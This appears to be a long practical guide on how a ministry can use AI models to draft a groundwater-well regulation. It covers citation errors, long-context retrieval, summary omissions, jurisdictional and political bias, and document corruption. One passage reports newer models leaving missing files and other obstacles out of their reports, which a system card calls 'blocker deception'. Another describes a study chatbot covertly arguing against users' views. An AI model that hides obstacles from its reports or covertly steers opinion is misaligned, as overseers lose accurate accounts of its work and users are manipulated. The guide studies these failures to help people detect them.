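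Demir scores such arrangements by their total cost:

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

where k is the cost of a wrong citation relative to a needless review. For 100 questions, Gemini alone costs 18.4k + 3.0, and the pair costs 9.4k + 12.7. The pair is therefore cheaper whenever k exceeds about 1.1. In a legal memorandum it nearly always will, because a needless review costs one lookup and a wrong citation can end up in court.

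In the Vals AI test, some products reported that they could not find the right documents. ChatGPT did so on eight questions, but then answered from what it had learned in training and sometimes earned partial credit. Such an answer may give the ministry a useful lead, but it has the same weaknesses as an answer from a model without a search tool.

### From "hallucination-free" to "reduces hallucination risk"

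LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares archived web pages and shows that vendors' claims have become more cautious. In 2023, Casetext wrote that its product CoCounsel "does not make up facts". LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI that year, promising "linked hallucination-free legal citations". It later changed the title of a 2024 blog post from "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" and deleted the opening paragraph. A lawyer who had already quoted that paragraph in court to explain why they had relied on the tool was fined $3,500.

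Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, first wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, though it also told lawyers to check the sources. *Beyond chatbots*, a more recent Thomson Reuters page, says that CoCounsel Legal "reduces hallucination risk". By contrast, LLRX found little evidence that Harvey, another legal AI company, ever promised output free of hallucinations.

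The newer wording is more accurate, but a buyer still can't tell from it how large the remaining risk is. The ministry should ask each vendor what its error rate is, which questions were used to measure it, and whether a real case cited for the wrong point counts as an error.

### Three questions for one citation

In an invented example, the tool suggests this sentence for the memorandum: "The ministry may require the owner of any private well to pay for yearly testing." It cites paragraph 31 of *Marsh v Regional Water Board*, a 2011 judgment. The official can check the citation by asking three questions.

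To check that a cited judgment exists, the official finds it in the database and confirms that the parties, court and year all match. This takes a minute and rules out only a fabricated citation.

**Does it say this?** Paragraph 31 states that owners must pay for yearly testing, but it begins, "The Board submits that", so this is the Board's argument. The court gives its decision in paragraph 44, where it accepts the argument only for wells that supply paying guests. The citation is therefore misgrounded. Searching the judgment for the tool's wording would not have revealed the error, because the words are there.

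The official could narrow the sentence to wells that supply paying guests, which the judgment does support.

**Is it still good law here?** *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority must support a claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court, among other things. The official confirms that *Marsh* comes from a court whose decisions apply in the ministry's country. A citator, a service that tracks how later cases treat a judgment, shows that no court has overruled *Marsh*. But parliament amended the statute in 2019 and municipalities now pay for the tests, so even the narrower sentence is out of date.

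The official has to check the rule as well as the case, because a citator may show only that the case still stands. In one example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI took an abortion standard from a judgment that no court had overturned and that carried a positive citator symbol. That judgment was describing an older case, which the Supreme Court had since overruled.

Statements without a citation need checking too. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software wrote the sentence first and then left out citations to any case Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If the tool still works that way, the missing citation would be the only visible sign of a problem.

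## Giving a model a long record to read

The ministry's consultation record contains 600 pages from 200 respondents. An official uploads all of it and asks whether anyone expects a shortage of laboratory capacity. The record is about 240,000 tokens long, which fits easily in many current models' context windows. The model may still fail to mention the laboratory's warning on page 412, because a passage in the window can have almost no influence on the answer.

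### How attention divides up a long text

Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gives every earlier token a relevance score and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)]

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, wᵢ is its weight, and N is the number of tokens. Since the total weight is fixed, every token added to the text reduces the weight of the others.

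Suppose one token in the laboratory's response scores 7 points higher than every other token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it receives 52% of the attention weight. In the full record, the same lead gives it less than 0.5%, and it would need a lead of about 12.5 points to receive 52% again. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a model can maintain the token's weight in longer texts if it has learned to score relevant text far enough above irrelevant text. Real models compute attention many times, in many layers, so a small weight in one computation does not mean that the passage is lost.

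Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call this effect crowding. They say models also use long windows poorly because the signals that mark a token's position weaken over long distances and because training includes too few examples at distant positions. Few documents run to 240,000 tokens, and even in those that do, the next word usually depends on the last few paragraphs. A model therefore gets far more practice at connecting neighbouring sentences than at connecting page 12 with page 590.

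Similar passages compete with each other most. If 30 other tokens score one point below the right one, together they receive 11 times its weight. A consultation record contains many such near matches because everyone answers the same questions. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this by always giving a model the right passage and varying what came with it. Passages that a search had selected as similar lowered accuracy more than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as the number grew. An official who adds every response that mentions laboratories, to be safe, may make the question harder for the model to answer.

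### Where the passage is

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) documented the best-known long-document failure. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 short documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle, slightly below the 56% it scored with no documents.

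Models have since become much better at finding a passage wherever it is. In a test called MRCR, the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs. It then has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the fifth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the version with eight identical requests:

| Length of the conversation in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
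|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The consultation record is slightly shorter than the conversations in the first row. If an official asks such a model for a named laboratory's response, where that response appears in the record should hardly matter. But an MRCR question describes exactly what to find, whereas the official who asks about laboratory capacity does not know about the warning on page 412 or how it is worded.

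### Matching words and connecting ideas

In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find a relevant passage that shares no important words with the question. They hid one sentence in a long text and asked about it. In one example, the sentence said that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question was which character had been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the word "Dresden" does not appear in the text.

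All 13 models in the test had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. On texts of 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half as well as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

A laboratory could raise the same difficulty by writing, "Our cold store is full by March, and two of our three analysts retire this year." This is a warning about capacity, but it doesn't contain the word "capacity" or "shortage".

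A model that matches words well in a long text can still be bad at making such connections. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on both skills. When the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on ordinary questions and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. A new method that adjusts the model's position signals to suit the question raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%.

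The same experiments included LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens a text by deleting words before the model reads it. With it, accuracy on the ordinary questions at 4,000 tokens dropped from 86.4% to 56.2%. The ministry should be wary of software that compresses the record to make it fit.

These are small models, and the ones in the original NoLiMa test date from early 2025 or before. Current frontier models are probably much better at this too, but their MRCR scores do not measure by how much, because MRCR does not require the model to make such a connection.

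Another problem with planted sentences is that they have nothing to do with the text around them, which makes them easier to find, as Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) point out in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. The researchers asked readers of recent novels to write pairs of nearly identical claims about the books, one true and one false. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, judged both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. As in a novel, one part of a legal document can depend on another far away. For example, an exemption in section 31 can change the meaning of a duty in section 4.

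In a more encouraging trial by Worledge and colleagues, an assistant helped students find specific facts in debt-collection files, but those files were less than a tenth as long as the consultation record.

### When length alone causes errors

Even a model that finds the right passage may use it less well in a long text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put everything needed to solve a problem at the start of a text, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. To check that the model could still find the information, they separately asked it to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

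The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. It also fell when they moved the information next to the question, so the distance between the two was not the only cause. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the filler. On a task that required adding three numbers from a list, Llama's score still dropped from 97% to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens.

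Crowding cannot explain that last result, because the model gives blocked tokens no weight. Du and colleagues suggest that models learn a bias towards certain positions in training, which is consistent with the shortage of long examples.

Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly but lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the same problems. The steepest falls are therefore a poor guide to the models a ministry would buy in late 2026.

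The study also tested an easily copied remedy, in which the model first recites the relevant passages and then answers the question in a fresh conversation that contains only those passages. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised a small Mistral model's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-document test. It gained 2 points even at 4,000 tokens, so part of the benefit may come from picking out the evidence, whatever the length of the text. In *UNREAL*, too, giving the model selected passages worked better than giving it the full text. Neither approach helps if the selection misses the relevant passage.

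### What summaries leave out

A two-page summary of a 600-page record leaves out more than 99% of it, so the ministry needs to know which omissions change the meaning. A high MRCR score offers little assurance that a model will avoid those omissions, because an instruction to "summarise the responses" does not specify what to look for.

A model can easily lose conditions and exceptions when it summarizes a long record. If a farmers' union supports yearly testing only if livestock wells are exempt, the summary might list the union as a supporter of yearly testing without mentioning the exemption. The ministry could then leave the exemption out of the regulation and be surprised when the union opposes it.

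Summaries can also turn a limited finding into a general one. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes such as "the treatment helped these patients" becoming "the treatment helps patients", or a description becoming a recommendation. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations.

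In that study, newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Many of the texts were abstracts of a few hundred words, so a long context window would not have helped. The models tested are more than a year old, and current ones may behave differently, but the official should not rely on adding "be accurate" to the instruction.

Suppose a doctor reports that 19 of 62 shallow wells in one valley exceeded the nitrate limit after a flood. If the model summarizes this as "Private wells often exceed the nitrate limit", it omits the depth, the valley and the flood, any of which could explain the result. The official could ask for a table with separate columns for the number of wells, their type, the place and the date, because an empty cell is easier to notice than a qualification missing from a sentence.

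Minority views pose a different problem, because a summary of the "main themes" tends to follow how often people mention something. If 120 of the 200 respondents send the same campaign letter and three laboratories warn that they cannot process the samples, the laboratories make up 1.5% of the responses. Their warning matters more than its frequency suggests, since it could make the regulation unworkable. The official can ask separately for every practical obstacle that anyone raises, however few people mention it, and for the views of each type of respondent. (Models may also represent some social groups less faithfully than others, which is a form of inherited bias.)

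For a claim such as "most respondents favoured yearly testing", the model should classify each response separately, with "unclear" and "did not answer" among the options. A spreadsheet can then count the classifications, and an official can check a sample of them.

Summarising summaries adds to the loss. If each round has an 80% chance of keeping an exception, the exception has about a 51% chance of surviving three rounds. The summaries that software makes during a long conversation carry the same risk, and OpenAI acknowledges that each one can leave out details. In its coding tool, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text. The ministry can likewise go back to the original responses for each new question.

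### Files the model never read

Sometimes the model receives only part of the document, or none of it. An upload can fail, a scanned letter can lack readable text, or software can pass on only the beginning of a long file. A user who then asks the model to "summarise the attached responses" wrongly assumes that it has them all.

OpenAI tested a version of this by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The company's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. A newer model can therefore make this error far less often, though 9% is still high for a ministry with dozens of attachments.

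More recent models have not improved steadily in this area. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) classifies this as "blocker deception". The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests, and extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. In these tests, unlike the one with the missing charts, the model encounters the obstacle, continues with the task and leaves the obstacle out of its report.

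The official can ask the model to list every file that it could not open or that it read only in part, but a model that omits a gap from its summary may also omit it from the list. The official can check more reliably by adding a different random code, such as "heron 4417", to the last page of a copy of each file and asking the model for all the codes. A missing or wrong code indicates a problem. A correct code, which the model could not have guessed, shows only that it had access to that page.

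### Working through the 600 pages

Suppose the consultation asked six questions, on testing frequency, costs, laboratories, exemptions, inspections and penalties. The official divides the record into 12 batches of about 50 pages, or 20,000 tokens, each, without splitting any response. The model then answers each question about each batch in a new conversation, which makes 72 runs.

The model reads the whole record six times, for a total of 1.44 million tokens, not counting the instructions. GPT-6 Astra's launch prices are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With 2,000 tokens of output per run, the job costs about $22, so cost is no reason to settle for a single summary.

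For each point, the model has to give:

- the respondent and the page number
- an exact quotation
- any condition, exception or limit attached to the point
- a one-sentence paraphrase

A simple program then searches the stated page for each quotation, ignoring line breaks, and flags any it cannot find. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds a similar requirement to the NoLiMa benchmark by making models cite the hidden sentence as well as answer the question, so a lucky guess is not enough. It uses texts of up to 1 million characters, about the length of the consultation record.

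An exact quotation can still mislead. A sentence that begins "We support yearly testing" may continue "only if the state pays". Someone should read the paragraph around every quotation the memorandum will use. Checking 194 quotations at one minute each takes a little over three hours, while reading the whole record at two minutes a page takes 20 hours.

### Estimating what the model missed

Checking quotations cannot reveal a point that the model never reported. To estimate how many there are, the official can plant passages in a copy of the record and see how many the model finds. If it finds f of k planted passages and reports F real points, the estimated number of real points it missed is

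missed = F × (k − f) / f

The formula works only if the model is equally likely to find a real point and a planted one. An odd sentence in the middle of an unrelated letter would stand out, as Karpinska and colleagues warn, and make the model seem better at finding points than it is. The planted passages should therefore match the style of the surrounding responses and appear throughout the batches. Some should use the words of the question, and others should make the point indirectly, as the sentence about the cold store and the retiring analysts does.

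An invented result for all six questions might look like this:

| Type of passage | Planted | Found | Real points reported | Estimated real points missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the question's words | 20 | 19 | 152 | 8 |
| Makes the point indirectly | 20 | 14 | 42 | 18 |

The model has found about 88% of the points overall, but only 70% of the indirect ones. Combining the two rows before applying the formula would raise the estimate of missed points from 26 to 41, because indirect passages make up half of the planted set but a much smaller share of the real points.

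With only 20 passages of each type, the estimates are rough. Finding 14 of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 48% to 86%, so the model may have missed between 7 and 45 indirect points. Even if it finds all 20, it could be missing up to 14% of such points.

The planted passages must never get into the official record, so the team should keep a list of them, work only on the copy and delete every planted point from the results. To avoid using invented text, the team can instead have an official read 60 randomly chosen pages before the model starts and mark every relevant point, then use those as the known passages. This takes about two hours and gives a more realistic test, but the sample may contain few indirect points.

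If the model misses too many of the planted passages, the official can run the questions again with different wording or another model and combine the results. Two runs that each find 70% of the indirect points would together find 91% if their misses were independent. The misses probably aren't independent, because a passage that is hard for one model to find is often hard for another, so the official should count how many planted passages the combined runs find.

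The official should also read some responses in full, whatever the test shows. If laboratories, medical associations and municipalities sent 15 of the 200 responses, at three pages each, reading those 15 would take about an hour and a half. One of them contains the warning on page 412.

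## Choosing wording and policy options without inheriting bias

The ministry must now decide what the regulation will require, so an official asks the model for policy options and a draft of the section on testing. The reply recommends licences, inspections and fines, sets a nitrate limit of 10 milligrams per litre, and states that a court will uphold the rules unless they are "arbitrary and capricious".

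The limit and the legal test are both real, but they come from American law. The American nitrate limit is 10 milligrams measured as nitrogen, while the European Union's is 50 milligrams measured as nitrate, which is nearly as strict. If the ministry copies the 10 but its laboratories report results as nitrate, its limit will be five times as strict as the EU's. A court in the ministry's country may ask whether a duty is proportionate instead of whether it is arbitrary. The reply also omits subsidised test kits.

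### Where the slant comes from

Some of the slant comes from the pretraining text. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) notes that only about 8% of the pretraining tokens for Meta's Llama 3 were non-English, and that American writers produce a disproportionate share of English web text. If "income tax" often appears near the names of American agencies in that text, a model writing about income tax is likely to produce those names.

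The people who write and rate examples also add their own preferences. A rater used to strong inspectorates may judge a licensing scheme more complete than a subsidy without meaning to favour it. *MillStone* (2025) cites one study in which pretraining on politically slanted text shifted models' output, and another in which pretrained models were fairly neutral but fine-tuned ones leaned left. Balancing the pretraining text therefore addresses only part of the problem.

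Models also favour whatever is most common. The temperature setting, T, changes each probability pᵢ to

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model lists inspections first with a probability of 0.6, licences with 0.3 and test kits with 0.1. At a temperature of T = 1, these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so test kits come first in one answer in 46 instead of one in 10.

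The same pull affects wording. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites growing evidence that models favour particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns, and *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports a slant towards Western styles. In a regulation, a stock phrase can replace a precise duty. An official who wants owners to test "within 14 days of a flood" may get "promptly after any significant flooding event", which sounds formal but is harder to enforce.

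### Whose law the model assumes

Wang and Suresh measured which country's rules a model uses when the prompt doesn't name a country. They gave four American and three Chinese models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese. With no further instruction, about 24% of the answers to English prompts relied on American law alone, and most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, the American share rose to 74.5%. Under the same instruction, 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts relied on Chinese law.

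The higher figure is probably the better guide to drafting, because a clause has no room to compare several countries, and an official who asks for "a section on penalties" is in effect asking for a single answer. The default also depends more on the prompt's language than on the developer's home country, since the Chinese models also gave American answers to English prompts. A ministry in Singapore that writes its prompts in Chinese could therefore get the rules of mainland China.

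The obvious remedy is to name the country and attach its statutes. Wang and Suresh did not test this, and a model can still mix up two legal systems covered in its training data. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark covering China, California and Germany, bases some of its wrong answers on this error, which it calls "jurisdiction confusion".

A scoring rule in *WildSEEK* (2026) is a useful checklist for the finished draft. When a question doesn't mention the United States, the rule penalises answers that treat American agencies as the main authorities, present dollar amounts as universal, apply American legal concepts without saying so, or cite American professional standards as the default. The penalty doesn't apply if the answer prominently states that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules.

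The official can search the well regulation for the same signs: agencies, amounts and limits, legal tests, and technical standards. This would catch "arbitrary and capricious" but miss a foreign rule written in local terms, such as a 30-day deadline for appeals in a country whose statute allows 60. A lawyer should therefore also ask where each number came from.

### Political slant and the missing option

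Whether to inspect wells, subsidise testing or leave owners alone is a political choice, and the wording of an instruction can affect which side a model takes. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. One test changed only the contested terms in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed commercial models.

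Such terms are not exact synonyms, so part of the shift may be a response to a real difference in meaning. Even so, an official who asks about "protecting groundwater" may get different options from one who asks about "red tape for well owners". (This is related to sycophancy, but the official need not have stated any opinion.)

Developers' own tests show better results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles. Of its five measures, asymmetric coverage is the closest to a missing policy option. It applies when a response emphasises one perspective or omits others when several are legitimate. Bias was low on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models.

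OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions, so it is little reassurance to a ministry whose requests are all about policy.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach a topic from opposite sides, and checks whether a model helps equally well with both. The scores for even-handedness were:

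| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A high score does not mean each answer is balanced. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. An official who asks for the case for licences may therefore get a good argument without learning that the model could have argued just as well for subsidies.

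In both tests, the main grader was a model from the company that ran the test. Anthropic repeated part of the work with other graders and found broadly similar results. However, its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. All of these models date from 2025.

### The objection to political questionnaires

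Many studies measure models' political leanings with a multiple-choice questionnaire. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the 62-statement Political Compass Test to eight small and medium-sized open models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, order of options and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instruction, language and answer format each changed the result considerably, so a single run can be misleading.

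A position near the centre of the map is also ambiguous. Random answers average out there, so a model that barely understands the questions can look moderate.

Tests of gender bias have a similar weakness. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Mistral model was the most biased of three when it had to choose from fixed answers and the least biased when it could answer freely. A ministry that chose a drafting model by its score on a fixed-answer questionnaire might therefore choose the wrong one.

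The objection is strongest against precise rankings. It does not rule out real slant, because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that wording shifted models' positions in both multiple-choice and free-text answers.

To keep the model from leaving out a whole category of options, the official can ask separately about each kind of measure: information, subsidies, legal duties, public testing services and no new rules. For each one, the model should give the strongest argument for it, the main drawback and who would pay. To find categories that the official has not thought of, the team can list every measure that respondents proposed in the consultation record.

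### When one group's needs sound less serious

Inherited bias can also affect how a model describes people. The clearest evidence comes from tests that change only one attribute of a person. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this at the London School of Economics with records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Each record described a person's care needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman made a second version of each with the person's sex swapped, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and had four models summarise both.

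Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the sexes on any measure. Google's Gemma, also released in 2024, used 4.7% more words about physical health for men than for women and 8.1% more about mental health. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. Two older models, BART and T5, showed some differences, but fewer than Gemma.

In one pair, Gemma described the man as having "a complex medical history" and the woman as living alone in a town house. In another, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "health complications" for the woman. Gemma very rarely invented details, so the differences came mainly from what it left out. A council that allocates care based on such summaries could give the man more help than a woman with the same needs.

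Both models are small and old by current standards, and Rickman cites other work in which Llama 3 did worse on different texts. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports gender bias in 15 of 16 studies (93.7%). Researchers tend to look for bias where they expect it, so this doesn't mean that 15 of 16 models are biased. The ministry has to test the model it uses on the work it wants done.

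### A swap test on the well regulation

The ministry can adapt Rickman's method to check whether the model treats well owners differently. The official writes two instructions for a section on missed testing deadlines. Both describe the same well, 30 metres deep and serving three houses, and both state that the section will apply to every owner. One gives a farm company as the typical owner, and the other gives a low-income household. Suppose the model returns these drafts:

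| | Farm company | Low-income household |
|---|---|---|
| Testing duty | Once a year | Once a year |
| Before a fine | Written warning and 28 days to comply | Nothing |
| Maximum fine | 1,500 euros | 1,000 euros |

The statement that the section covers everyone is essential because the differences might otherwise be justified. The law may allow higher fines for companies or require relief for people who can't pay. For a similar reason, Rickman excluded records where a swap would have changed the situation itself, such as those that mentioned domestic violence.

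The official might conclude that the model gives companies a second chance that it denies to poor households. But even two drafts from the same instruction can differ by chance. Suppose it includes a warning in 60% of drafts, whoever the owner is. The chance that two drafts disagree is then

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

In half of those cases, only the company gets the warning. A model with no bias would therefore produce this result about one time in four.

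To separate bias from chance, the official writes 40 different situations, varying the depth of the well, the number of houses and the type of breach, and runs one pair for each:

| Which drafts include a warning | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 17 |
| Neither | 7 |
| Only the company's | 13 |
| Only the household's | 3 |

The 24 pairs with matching drafts do not favour either owner, so the comparison rests on the other 16. If the type of owner made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3, in either direction, is

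2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 2.1%

Chance is now a poor explanation. If only five pairs differed, even a 5 to 0 split would be weaker evidence, because it would occur by chance 6% of the time.

Fines need the same check. Suppose the maximum fine averages 300 euros higher for companies, and the differences between paired drafts have a standard deviation of 800 euros. With 40 pairs, the standard error of the average is 800/√40, or about 126 euros, so the true gap is probably between 50 and 550 euros. The ministry may well want lower fines for poor households, but it should decide that openly rather than adopt it from a draft.

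A few precautions make the result more trustworthy:

- The situations have to differ. Forty runs of one situation would show only how the model handles that situation. For a similar reason, Wang and Suresh did not treat their 2,520 answers as independent, and checked that the pattern held in each of the seven models.
- The team should choose two or three features to compare before it sees any drafts. If it compares 20 unrelated features and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it has a 64% chance of at least one.
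- Whoever grades the drafts should not know which owner the instruction named. If software does the grading, it needs a test too. Rickman rejected one program for measuring tone because it scored the original records differently after only the sex had changed.

If the 40 pairs show no difference, a small bias may still exist. Gemma's 4.7% difference in health words was detectable because Rickman counted more than 29,000 of them. If the 40 pairs do show a difference, the official can leave the typical owner out of the instruction and have the team decide whether every owner gets a warning.

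### Whether a draft changes the drafter's mind

Experiments on writing assistants suggest that officials often won't notice and correct the slant in a draft, which makes it more harmful. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

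Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Participants' views moved towards the assistant's, and most didn't notice that its suggestions were biased. The suggestions influenced participants more than similar arguments presented as ordinary text did.

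*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with an assistant shift from producing their own ideas to judging and extending the assistant's. An official who starts from the model's list of licences, inspections and fines may refine those options without considering others. Longer suggestions may make this worse. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which whole paragraphs influenced writers' opinions more than shorter suggestions did, and a model drafting a regulation supplies whole sections.

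A large field experiment seems to point the other way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved support for a specific proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

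The covert arguments had little effect partly because people rarely saw them. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. Those who did typically saw a few sentences about it in a conversation about something else. In a separate part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. The table compares the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's views vary.

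| Type of influence | Shift in attitude |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments in everyday use | 0.034 |
| Quietly slanted chatbot, assigned topic | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

Drafting most resembles the middle row, because the official has to work on the topic and reads everything the model writes about it. The 1-point result therefore gives the ministry little reassurance. But the middle row may overstate the risk, since the researchers told that chatbot to take a side, and an ordinary drafting model has no such instruction. Civil servants who know the subject may also be harder to sway than study participants.

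Warning people about bias has had mixed results. In the Williams-Ceci experiments, warnings made no difference, whether they came before or after the writing. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT persuaded people less after they read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that warnings helped when people classified images of tissue samples. A general reminder to "watch for bias" doesn't give an official a partisan reason to resist the model, as the ChatGPT warning did, or a task with right answers, like classifying images.

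Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation looks more promising. In an experiment described in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who first recorded their own plan, reasons and confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than those who did not.

The ministry's team can do the same in half an hour. Before anyone opens the model's reply, each member writes down the options worth considering and whether an owner should get a warning before a fine. If two members list subsidised test kits, the team will notice that the model left them out.

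## Revising a long document over many rounds

The regulation is now drafted, and the finance department, the laboratories and the ministry's lawyers send comments. Over the next month, an official asks the model for 20 changes, such as "shorten the definitions" or "move the exemptions into one section", and the model returns all 40 pages each time.

A model that returns a whole document generates every token again, including those on pages that nobody wanted to change. Copying is fairly easy for a model, because the original is in the context window and makes the right next token very probable. But the draft is about 16,000 tokens long, so 20 versions require about 320,000 correct choices. A wrong choice looks like any other word and can introduce silent corruption, an unrequested change that the model does not report.

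### What one changed word can do

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark that plants discrepancies in contracts, gives the example of a clause under which employees "shall receive" overtime pay at one and a half times the normal rate. If "shall" becomes "may" and management decides the amount, the clause breaks American overtime law. Changing "may" to "shall" can do as much harm. If an inspector "may" fine an owner who misses a test, the inspector can give a warning instead, but "shall" removes that choice.

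Defined terms tend to drift when a model revises one section and leaves the others alone. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal text, counts alternating between "automobile" and "vehicle" as a consistency error, but not replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout. Some variation is harmless. For example, *Better Call CLAUSE* does not treat "the Effective Date" and "the Commencement Date" as a contradiction when both clearly refer to the same day. But a ministry that uses both terms may have to convince a court that they mean the same day.

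Cross-references can go wrong even if the model copies every word correctly. Suppose the team inserts a new section 7, so the old section 8 becomes section 9. A penalty for breaching "section 9" now applies to people who breach the old section 8. The error is easy to miss because the sentence still reads well and section 9 still exists.

### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Revision is hard to test because a document can have many acceptable revisions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research address this problem in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. In each test, a model changes a document and then, in a new session, tries to reverse the change. A perfect editor would restore the original, so any difference in meaning is an error.

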